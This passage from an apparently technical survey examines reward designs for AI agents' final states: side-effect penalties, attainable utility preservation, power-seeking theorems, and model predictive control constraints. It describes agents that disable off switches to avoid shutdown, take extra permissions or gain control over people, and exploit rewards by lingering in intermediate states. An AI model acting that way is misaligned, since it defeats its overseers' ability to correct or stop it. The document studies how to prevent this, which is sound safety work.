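The experiments compared agents with no auxiliary reward, with a reward for reversibility, and with the future-task reward with and without a baseline. The exact version computes reachability between states in full. The learned version instead uses a small neural network to estimate how reachable a goal state is from a starting state. Both versions estimate the auxiliary reward from ten randomly drawn future tasks. The next table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training, across 10 runs for the exact version and 50 for the learned one.

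| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

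The exact version with a baseline made no mistakes wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The learned version could handle that puzzle but prevented only about two-thirds of the damage. In Box it caused 0.22 side effects per episode, compared with 0 for the exact version, and in Vase it did worse than the simple reversibility reward. The network was tiny, so a larger one might do better. The baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 in one world and made no difference in the other four, presumably because nothing there moves on its own.

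Unlike these worlds, the 2018 experiments included an off switch, which would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. The agent disabled the switch when relative reachability compared the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing, and penalised only losses of reachability. It left the switch alone when the penalty also covered gains, or when the comparison was with the starting state.

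This result is a serious concern for the future-task method, which also runs the baseline from the start and ignores gains. A cap removes the reward for acquiring power but does not penalize acquiring it. In the payment example, EXPAND scores lower than CAREFUL only because obtaining the permissions takes time. If the permissions sped up the current repair enough to raise the repair's reward above 8, EXPAND would again score higher.

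### Who chooses the default and the tasks?

The method requires choosing a baseline policy and a distribution over future tasks instead of listing forbidden side effects. Krakovna and colleagues assume the baseline is given and say that choosing it is outside the scope of their work. They stress that it represents what happens by default, not what is safe.

This can hide real harm. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so a stepwise penalty would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues point out that the initial mode has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. The problem could also arise with the payment service. Suppose the outage, left alone, would have become permanent and blocked the same four tasks as QUICK's fault. Every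 option would then get credit for only six tasks, and QUICK would score highest, with 16 points against 14 and 13.

An expert could write a safe default policy for each application, but that is slow and not always possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The reference point is an agent that always hands over the decision. Kosoy's proposal measures performance rather than side effects, but its reference point would probably suit a moving car better than doing nothing.

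The task distribution raises a similar difficulty. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, losing a trivial arrangement of objects counts as much as losing something people need. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues argue that some statement of value is unavoidable. In their example, a chemical plant penalized by the mass of its waste would receive a smaller penalty for releasing a little toxic waste than for releasing a larger amount of oxygen. Turner and colleagues agree that the uncertainty about future goals is hard to specify, and call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

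The designer must also choose whose future tasks count. In the 2020 method, $V_i$ measures what the agent itself could do next. If the fault left by QUICK costs customers money but blocks none of the agent's own tasks, the method does not penalise it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the agent a terminal value based on the expected returns of others who will act in the same environment. In the paper's test world, agents need a single shared key to enter a factory, and an agent that ignores the others keeps the key when it leaves. In a variant with two agents acting at once, returning the key lowered the first agent's total reward by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it even when the second's reward had a weight of only about 0.011.

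Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version in which each value function is capped at its value in the starting state. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll. Without the cap, the first agent moves the doll closer to most of the others. With the cap, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm one of them. The terminal value applies only when the agent finishes, so an agent that expects a low score may have a reason never to finish. They prove that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting.

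### Homes, restaurants and known tasks

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that attainable utility preservation, a related penalty, reduced side effects in environments far larger than Box. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked at side effects when evaluating language-model agents, not when training them.

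The closest match in larger worlds comes from robot planning. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move one block and puts another, which is in the way, in a blue region. The next task needs that region, so the robot has to move the second block again. An anticipatory planner avoids this by choosing the final state that minimises the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of the next one. This objective has the same structure as the future-task reward, except that the planner is given the probability of each real task.

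*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) used a neural network to estimate the expected cost of later tasks in simulated buildings. Planning with this estimate lowered the cost of a sequence of tasks by 5.38% in homes and 31.5% in a restaurant, compared with planning for one task at a time.

*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) extended the approach to several robots with different abilities. If a cleaning robot leaves a dirty bowl on the counter, the cook has to call it back before the next dish, which adds 100 seconds. With three robots in a restaurant, the average time per task was 377 seconds when each robot planned only for its current task, 321 when each also considered its own next task, and 299 when each considered all three robots' next tasks. In a separate test, learned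 estimates worked nearly as well as exact ones. Both led to 283 seconds per task when a call for help added 100 seconds. When a call added 300 seconds, exact estimates led to 337 seconds per task and learned estimates to 352. Planning with the learned estimates was at least five times faster.

These results are encouraging for learned estimates of what a state leaves possible, but they measure convenience for the robots. The cost doesn't include damage to things that aren't part of any robot's task. The planners also have no baseline, so they can gain by changing things nobody asked them to change. In the 2024 experiments, letting robots rearrange a home before they received any task, and then plan ahead as usual, cut costs by 40.6%, far more than planning ahead alone. In the 2026 restaurant, an idle cleaning robot cut the other robots' average cost from 507 seconds to 263 by tidying up between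 their tasks. A restaurant owner may well want that, but it is interference under the definition that Krakovna and colleagues use, and the score would equally reward the robot for removing somebody's dinner if it were in the way.

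## Does it matter whether the final state is penalised or rewarded?

Whether the final state is penalised or rewarded makes little difference to an agent's incentive to seek power. That incentive depends mainly on whether the score stops rising once the final state is good enough. Using only penalties, so that the score never goes above zero, does little by itself to reduce it.

### Why the sign alone changes nothing

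Suppose every episode lasts exactly $T$ steps, and the designer subtracts a constant $k$ from the terminal value of every state. The return becomes

$$G_0' = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T \big(F(s_T) - k\big) = G_0 - \gamma^T k$$

Subtracting a constant $k$ from every terminal value lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If $k$ is larger than the highest terminal value, every final state is penalised, but the agent behaves as before. Subtracting a constant from the reward at each step has no effect either, for the same reason. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the general rule that preferences between policies do not depend on the scale or shift of the reward.

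In the payment example, the lasting effects of QUICK, CAREFUL and EXPAND are −36, 0 and +18. Subtracting 18 from each gives −54, −18 and 0, none of which is a reward. The sums fall to −44, −10 and 7, but EXPAND still beats CAREFUL by 17. The incentive to keep the permissions is therefore the same, although keeping them now avoids a penalty instead of earning a bonus.

The argument fails when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. Suppose the terminal value is −10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Stopping now is worth −10, while idling for five steps first is worth about −5.9. An agent that could idle forever would never incur the penalty. If the terminal value were +10, the agent would have a reason to stop at once. Adding a constant to the reward for each step has the opposite effect, because positive rewards encourage long episodes and negative rewards encourage short ones,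 as in Kobayashi's example of an agent that fails as fast as it can.

### A penalty can also be a reason to take control

A more promising design counts lasting harms and ignores lasting advantages. It removes the +18 for EXPAND and leaves the other two options unchanged, so it is more than a shift. The sums are then −26 for QUICK, 8 for CAREFUL and 7 for EXPAND, so the agent chooses CAREFUL.

This works only because nothing else threatens the final state. Suppose an unrelated program keeps corrupting the payment records, which costs 3 in every later period unless the agent holds the extra permissions and can block it. Over all later periods this hazard costs 27. The cost-only score now includes it:

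| Option | Reward in the episode | Lasting cost | Cost-only sum | Change from the baseline | Sum with a capped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUICK | 10 | −63 | −53 | −36 | −26 |
| CAREFUL | 8 | −27 | −19 | 0 | 8 |
| EXPAND | 7 | 0 | 7 | +27 | 7 |

Under the penalty-only score, EXPAND wins by 26, compared with 17 when the permissions earned a bonus. It would still win with a far smaller hazard, as long as the hazard lowered the score by more than about 0.11 per period. People can also be the hazard. If they might later do something that lowers the score, a penalty-only score gives the agent a reason to gain control over them.

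The last column uses a capped penalty, which compares the final state with the baseline and ignores any improvement:

$$F_{\text{cap}}(s_T) = \min\big(F(s_T) - F(b_T),\, 0\big)$$

Here $b_T$ is the baseline state when the episode ends. For simplicity, we assume that somebody else would have repaired the service without leaving a fault, so the baseline contains only the hazard and is worth −27. CAREFUL receives no penalty because it leaves the world no worse than the baseline. EXPAND leaves the world better than the baseline but receives no reward for the improvement.

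Both parts of the formula are necessary. Without the cap, subtracting the baseline is only another constant shift, and EXPAND would win by 34 to 8. Capping at zero without subtracting the baseline gives the cost-only score, which also selects EXPAND.

The cap must also apply to each effect separately, as it does in relative reachability. Suppose the hazard does 4 of damage per period and a fourth option combines QUICK's shortcut with the permissions, earning 9. This option causes 36 of damage and prevents 36, so under a cap on the total it receives no penalty and beats CAREFUL. With separate caps, the prevented damage doesn't offset the damage caused, and the option scores −27.

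The result depends on estimating the baseline well, and an estimate that is too high is much more dangerous than one that is too low. In the original hazard example, the true baseline is −27 and any estimate between −61 and −26 still selects CAREFUL, so the estimate can be 34 too low but only 1 too high. Above −26, the agent is penalised for part of a hazard it didn't cause, and EXPAND wins. Below −61, QUICK's fault looks almost normal, and QUICK wins.

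A capped penalty also partly solves the timing problem. An agent whose final state is no worse than the baseline receives zero whenever it stops, so the terminal value gives it no reason to stop sooner or later. But an agent that has done damage can still reduce its discounted penalty by prolonging the episode.

The drawback of the cap is that the agent has no reason to block the hazard, even if the company would want it to. The company would have to make blocking the hazard part of the task.

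### Penalising gains as well as losses

A cap doesn't discourage an agent from acquiring power that helps with the current task, so a stricter design penalises gains in ability too. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the agent auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them.

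For auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The reward under attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator adds up the changes, and the absolute value makes a gain count as much as a loss. Dividing by the denominator turns the total into a fraction of what the agent could achieve if it did nothing. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. AUP applies the penalty at every step, not only to the final state.

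A designer could apply the same idea to the final state in the version of the payment example with follow-up tasks, where QUICK blocks 4 tasks and EXPAND adds 4. If each task blocked or added lowers the score by 1, QUICK scores 6, CAREFUL 8 and EXPAND 3. If the permissions sped up the current repair enough, EXPAND could earn 9 before any penalty. It would then win under a capped penalty, but a penalty on gains would cut its score to 5, and CAREFUL would win.

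Turner and colleagues' own reason for penalising gains concerns correction. If the agent would be shut down by default, then staying on improves its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not discourage it from hiding from its operators. They tested this and other design choices in five gridworlds, each of which offers the agent one particular mistake:

- In Options, it can push a crate into a corner for good.
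- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode within two steps.
- In Offset, a version of the 2018 conveyor-belt test, it can put the rescued vase back on the belt.
- In Interference, it can stop a pallet on its way to a person.

The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions, none of which mentioned crates, people or vases. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world.

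| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with inaction since the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, learned without a world model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
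| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The losses-only version is the closest to a capped penalty, and its only failure was disabling the off switch. Relative reachability failed there for the same reason, as it had in the 2018 off-switch experiment.

The learned version also penalised gains but disabled the switch anyway, because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Staying on forever then has a value of 250. But an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next step, so the measured difference between disabling it now and waiting is only 1. The successful version used a model of the world to compare what would happen several steps later.

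Surprisingly, random goals work, and in Options as few as five were enough. This is probably because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one often ruins others. On the podcast AXRP, Turner said later experiments in larger environments needed only one auxiliary goal, and that the penalised agent sometimes earned more task reward than an agent trained on the task alone.

### What the stricter penalty forbids

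AUP counts a new ability as an impact whether or not anybody wants it. If the company asked the agent to install a tool that made four more tasks possible, the penalty would be the same as for taking the permissions. A designer can lower $\lambda$ to allow the tool, but that also reduces the penalty for taking the permissions. Turner told AXRP that firms would face competitive pressure to loosen such a setting a little further each time, and that this could end badly if one of them loosened it too far.

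AUP can also discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. As Turner pointed out in the interview, the agent in the example of the open door and the vase is penalised for opening the door and again for closing it. Saving the vase also changes the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing.

Ending the episode also counts as a loss of ability, because the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. In the gridworlds that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the penalty for finishing equals its weight, $\lambda$. The agent therefore gains $1-\lambda$ by finishing, which is 0.33 at the default weight of 0.67. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes. This is the same problem with variable-length episodes, but here it is caused by a penalty meant to make the agent passive.

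*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three further limits of AUP. The designer must compute the best achievable return for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given safety target, and has no guarantee about how often the agent will violate that target. Turner himself thought AUP would discourage manipulation only insofar as it is a way to gain power, and that nobody should call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible (willing to accept correction).

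### Rewarding control directly

The opposite policy is to reward the agent for empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of its control over the future. For a state $s$ it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions $A$ and what it later observes, $O$:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O \mid s)$$

Mutual information measures how much the observations reveal about the actions. If the agent can bring about any of $n$ distinguishable outcomes with certainty, its empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits.

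If each follow-up task in the payment example counts as one such outcome, QUICK leaves the agent with 2.6 bits of empowerment, CAREFUL with 3.3 and EXPAND with 3.8. A terminal reward for empowerment never makes CAREFUL the best choice, because CAREFUL beats QUICK only if a bit is worth more than about 2.7 and beats EXPAND only if a bit is worth less than about 2.1. As the reward per bit increases, the agent switches directly from QUICK, which causes the fault, to EXPAND, which keeps the permissions.

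Penalising an agent's empowerment instead of rewarding it does not help. Some researchers have considered minimising empowerment, on the theory that agents with less control cause smaller side effects. In the payment example this always favours QUICK, because the fault it leaves reduces what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too heavily on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. AUP penalises distance from the default, so it rewards neither extreme.

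It also matters whose control the designer measures. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cites experiments in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversarial, while agents that maximised it were helpful. A terminal reward for what people can do after the episode would at least count the customers' losses from the fault. But if the reward has no cap, the agent can still earn more of it by making changes nobody requested.

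### What the power-seeking theorems imply for final states

The calculations so far used particular numbers. A set of theorems addresses the more general question of how often a reward function favours gaining power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* measures the power of a state by averaging over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

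$V^*_R$ is the return of the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can stay forever in whichever of two states has the higher reward has a power of 2/3.

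The paper defines what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can stop in state A or go to a junction that leads to B or C. If rewards are assigned at random and the discount factor is near 0, going to the junction is best about half the time, because only the next state's reward matters. With a discount factor near 1, the junction is best about two-thirds of the time, because it leads to two of the three final states.

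The paper proves two main results of this kind. The first applies when one action gives access to a copy of every option another action offers, plus others. At every discount factor, at least as many reassignments then favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The second result doesn't require the two sets to match as closely, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Such agents tend to avoid any particular state they can never leave, and shutdown is usually modelled as such a state.

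This tendency remains in a short episode if the final state has a value. An agent that cares only about where it ends up is much like one that maximises average reward, because both compare the final states they can reach. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player. Suppose the three possible final states are death, a cherry and an apple, with values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six orders, and survival leads to the best outcome in the other four.

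They extend the argument to agents that don't choose perfectly, provided that the training process is retargetable, meaning that changing its reward can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The agent's reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, so most such rewards favour leaving.

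Whether training produces this behaviour depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room under any reward in the class Turner and Tadepalli consider, so swapping rewards can't make it leave. A better algorithm might find a sword a few rooms away as well as the key in the first room. The agent can then stay if the key is worth more, but it leaves to get the sword if the designer swaps the two values. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

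They also distinguish between redirecting an agent's choice of action and redirecting its choice of final outcome, and consider the first less concerning but also less useful. This distinction matters for terminal values because they are a way of making an agent choose between final outcomes.

The power in these examples is mostly useful before the episode ends. The Pac-Man player stays alive to reach a better final state, but need not have any power once it gets there. A bootstrapped value adds a separate incentive because it also rewards power that remains at the end. A capped penalty can remove both incentives. If shutdown during the episode would leave the world no worse than the baseline, the agent would get the maximum terminal score by shutting down, so the terminal value gives it no reason to resist, though the task reward still may.

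### Do the theorems show that agents will seek power?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have tried to prove too much with these theorems. Of the five objections he raises in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the most relevant here is that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. Counting reassigned rewards shows what might happen if nobody used judgement in choosing the reward. An agent with a fixed goal has no reason to care what it would have done under a different one. In Thorstad's example, a person could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most reassignments of moral value favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to attack her.

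Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the designer describes the final states. Suppose the designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as alike, but then counting states is also weak evidence about whether it would avoid shutdown. If the agent would instead prefer Dreamland, designers could easily get it to give up power by adding such a network.

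*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* already accepts that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warns that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. Both points seem right. When a designer writes down a terminal value, it is best to check whether that particular function rewards power, as in the hazard table. The counting argument is more useful when nobody knows exactly what the function rewards, for example because a neural network learned it.

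Thorstad's other main objection concerns how strong a conclusion the theorems support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. For comparison, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank to get it. The theorems mainly support the first claim, while arguments about catastrophe need the third.

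The 2026 paper also argues that modern systems understand what people want well enough to avoid the crudest mistakes. To illustrate, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents trained with reinforcement learning, because a good answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what a system will do when the harmful action earns more reward.

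Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney's model attaches value only to final outcomes, so it fits the question of terminal values unusually well. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome, and its goals are a random assignment of values to outcomes. The defence is only partial because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, and in those cases the claim yields no prediction.

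The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If one option would let the agent obtain any outcome it wants, that option is at least as good as the others whatever its goal. An agent in a one-hour episode will rarely have such an option, so Tarsney's result is probably more worrying for agents with long horizons. Tarsney does not endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, and is unsure how hard it will be to train such tendencies out of an agent.

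An older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad discusses, suggests a risk in limiting penalties. In the model, an agent can move resources between regions. If the most it can lose by ruining a region is $c$, and it can gain more than $c$ by using that region's resources elsewhere, every optimal strategy uses them. Thorstad suggests limiting how much utility an agent can gain, which makes the trade less attractive. A capped penalty limits gains in the same way, but if the designer also limited the penalty for damage, the agent could do damage in exchange for a fixed maximum penalty.

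### When the reward is for a means to an end

Power and other abilities are usually valuable only because of what an agent can do with them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that rewarding such a means, even slightly, can make an agent stop short of the end. Their example has three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0, and the agent takes a long time to leave it.
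- The instrumental state gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal gives a large reward, $M$, and then returns the agent to the common state.

The best policy is to keep going round. Suppose $M$ is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. Each round then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, for an average of 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Going round earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

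Ordinary bootstrapping adds the estimated value only once, so it does not create this loop by itself. The danger comes from rewarding the same state repeatedly. Suppose one long episode covers many shifts, and a maintenance agent gets a reward of 2 at the end of each shift in which it still has its only spare part. Fitting the part would give it a reward of 8 once. Without discounting, an agent with more than four shifts left gets more reward by never fitting the part than by fitting it now.

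One way to avoid this is to reward changes in a state's usefulness instead of its level. Marklund and colleagues mention a classic method of this kind by Ng, Harada and Russell. If $\Phi(s)$ is the usefulness of a state, the agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode these payments add up to

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change the starting state, so only a terminal value remains. The agent no longer gets any reward for staying in a useful state. But if $\Phi$ is high for a final state in which the agent has extra permissions, the method still rewards the agent once for having them.

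Designers may also reward means to an end without intending to. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip. They probably also consider what the last state makes possible, which amounts to adding their own terminal value. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and each clip shows a single step, with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward stays in the instrumental state.

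Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. Climbing the ladder is a step towards getting a key, and the learned reward rose as the agent climbed. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the therapist earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it may keep repeating that exercise, because a cured patient would no longer need it.

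The last example concerns shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, they may prefer clips in which it takes steps towards shutdown. A reward learned from those preferences could then be high for the steps themselves, which would give the agent a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and its exact definition of confusion probably won't fit real learned rewards. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful intermediate ones are easy to revisit. Van Roy describes a possible remedy that assumes people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns the two separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small error is enough to keep the agent from the goal.

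## Can limits on where an agent may stop guarantee long-run safety?

The methods described so far give the final state a score, which the agent can trade against reward. A designer can instead forbid the agent from ending in certain states, however much reward it would earn there. Control engineers have long used such a rule in planners that look only a few steps ahead. They can prove that the rule keeps the planner safe indefinitely, as long as the planner's model of the world is accurate and the designer has a working fallback.

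### Plans that must end somewhere safe

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans $N$ steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, dates the idea to 1963 and its first successes, in chemical plants, to the 1970s. Engineers usually minimise costs, but with rewards the planning problem is

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r(s_k,a_k) + F(s_N) \qquad \text{subject to} \quad s_k \in S, \;\; s_N \in S_f$$

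Here $S$ is the set of safe states, and $S_f$ is a smaller set in which every plan must end. The requirement $s_N \in S_f$ is called a terminal constraint. For it to work, $S_f$ must be invariant under some fallback controller, which means that if the controller takes over in $S_f$, it keeps the state there forever.

In an example with invented numbers, a car is approaching an obstacle. Its speed is always a multiple of 5 metres per second, up to 20. At the start of each second, the car can change its speed by at most 5, and it then travels at the new speed for that second. Under full braking, it needs 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres to stop from 20, 15 metres from 15, 5 metres from 10, and none from 5. The planner looks two seconds ahead and tries to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything.

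A car is travelling at 20 metres per second with 45 metres of clear road ahead, and it needs 30 metres to stop. Its planner looks two seconds ahead. Without a terminal constraint, the planner keeps the car at the same speed, because two more seconds would use only 40 metres. One second later, only 25 metres remain and the car can no longer stop in time. A terminal constraint rules out this plan by requiring every plan to end with at least the braking distance still clear.

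| Second | Speed, no constraint | Road left (m) | Speed, with constraint | Road left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | collision | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Both planners have the same objective and two-second horizon. The second stops in time because the designer calculated the braking distances beforehand and used them to define $S_f$.

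### Why the planner never runs out of safe plans

A planner that is safe now could still reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints, as the first car does at second 2. Recursive feasibility is the property that this never happens. Grüne credits the now standard treatment to a survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), *Constrained model predictive control*. A lecture based on that survey, Keviczky's *Receding Horizon Control* (2006), gives the proof, which has four steps:

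1. Suppose the planner has found a plan $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ that passes only through safe states and ends at $s_N$ in $S_f$.
2. It carries out $a_0$. If the model is accurate, the world is now in $s_1$, as predicted.
3. The planner can drop $a_0$ from the old plan and add the fallback's action at the end. The states $s_1$ to $s_N$ already satisfied the constraints. The fallback's action is within the machine's limits, and the new final state is in $S_f$ because the set is invariant.
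4. At least one acceptable plan therefore exists at the next step. The same argument applies at every later step.

In the car example, the first plan is to drive at 15 for two seconds. After one second, the planner can keep the rest of that plan and add a step of the fallback, so the car drives at 15 and then brakes to 10. This leaves 5 metres of road, exactly enough to stop. The planner can choose a better plan if there is one, but it never has to. It may never use the fallback, as long as the fallback remains available.

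The simplest invariant set is a resting point, such as a stationary car. This is easy to verify but restrictive, because the car needs four seconds to stop from a speed of 20, and a planner that looks only two seconds ahead would have no acceptable plan at that speed. A larger set permits a shorter horizon, but Grüne notes that invariant sets are generally very difficult to construct.

The proof does not use the terminal value $F$, which affects how well the controller performs. Keviczky gives an example in which planning two steps ahead makes a system unstable but planning three steps ahead does not. The usual remedy is to set $F$ to the total cost of running the fallback forever. A bootstrapped value instead estimates the return from continuing the agent's own policy, so it can include credit for what the agent would later do with extra power. The fallback is usually a simple controller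 that would do little with that power.

In the payment service, suppose that the fallback is to leave everything alone and that a lasting fault counts as a failure. The constraint then rules out QUICK, even if it earned 1,000 instead of 10. CAREFUL and EXPAND both end in acceptable states, and the constraint adds no reward for safety beyond the required level, so CAREFUL is chosen because it earns 8 and EXPAND earns 7. The designer did not have to assign a numerical value to the fault, which every earlier method required in some form.

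### When is a penalty as good as a constraint?

Most reinforcement learning agents have no planner that can reject a plan, so designers often replace the constraint with a large penalty for failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out when the penalty is equivalent to the constraint. It starts from the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car too close to an obstacle to stop has left the kernel before it crashes.

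Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty $p^*$ exists above which every optimal policy avoids failure from any state in the kernel, and also earns as much reward as any safe policy could. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an agent that never fails never pays it. In discrete time a sufficient penalty is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{D}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{D+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

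$D$ is the longest possible delay between leaving the kernel and failing. $R_U$ is the highest reward per step during that delay, so the first term in the brackets bounds the reward an agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest reward for one that does, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

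The factor $1/\gamma^D$ usually matters most. Suppose QUICK's fault has no effect for 20 periods and then shuts the service down permanently. QUICK earns 2 more than CAREFUL, so the penalty must exceed $2/0.9^{20}$, or about 16.5, with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 2.1 million with a discount factor of 0.5. If the episode ends before the failure and the return includes no estimate of what follows, no penalty is large enough, because the agent never receives it.

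One of the paper's examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 point per second while it falls off the near edge. Crossing the shelf takes 5 seconds. If rewards lose about 63% of their weight with each second of delay and the fall lasts 1 second, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 points to make crossing the better option. If the fall lasts 5 seconds, the penalty must exceed about 295. A longer horizon doesn't always lower the required penalty, because it also gives more weight to the points the robot loses while crossing.

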